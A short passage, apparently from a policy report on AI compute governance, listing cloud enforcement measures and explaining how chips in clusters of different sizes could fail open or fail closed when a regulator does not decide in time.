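| Cloud enforcement | Checks on the customer's real owner; a reporting level; shared totals; a duty to suspend service; outside audits; separate rules for developers that own their chips |

Any rule with a gate must also state what happens when the authority fails to decide in time. Chips can fail closed (stop) or fail open (keep running). A regulator could let clusters of up to 20,000 chips fail open for 30 days, since each cluster could complete only about a fifth of the threshold in that time. A cluster of a million chips would reach a fifth of the threshold in 14 hours, so it would have to fail closed almost immediately, and its owner would need a guaranteed answer within hours.
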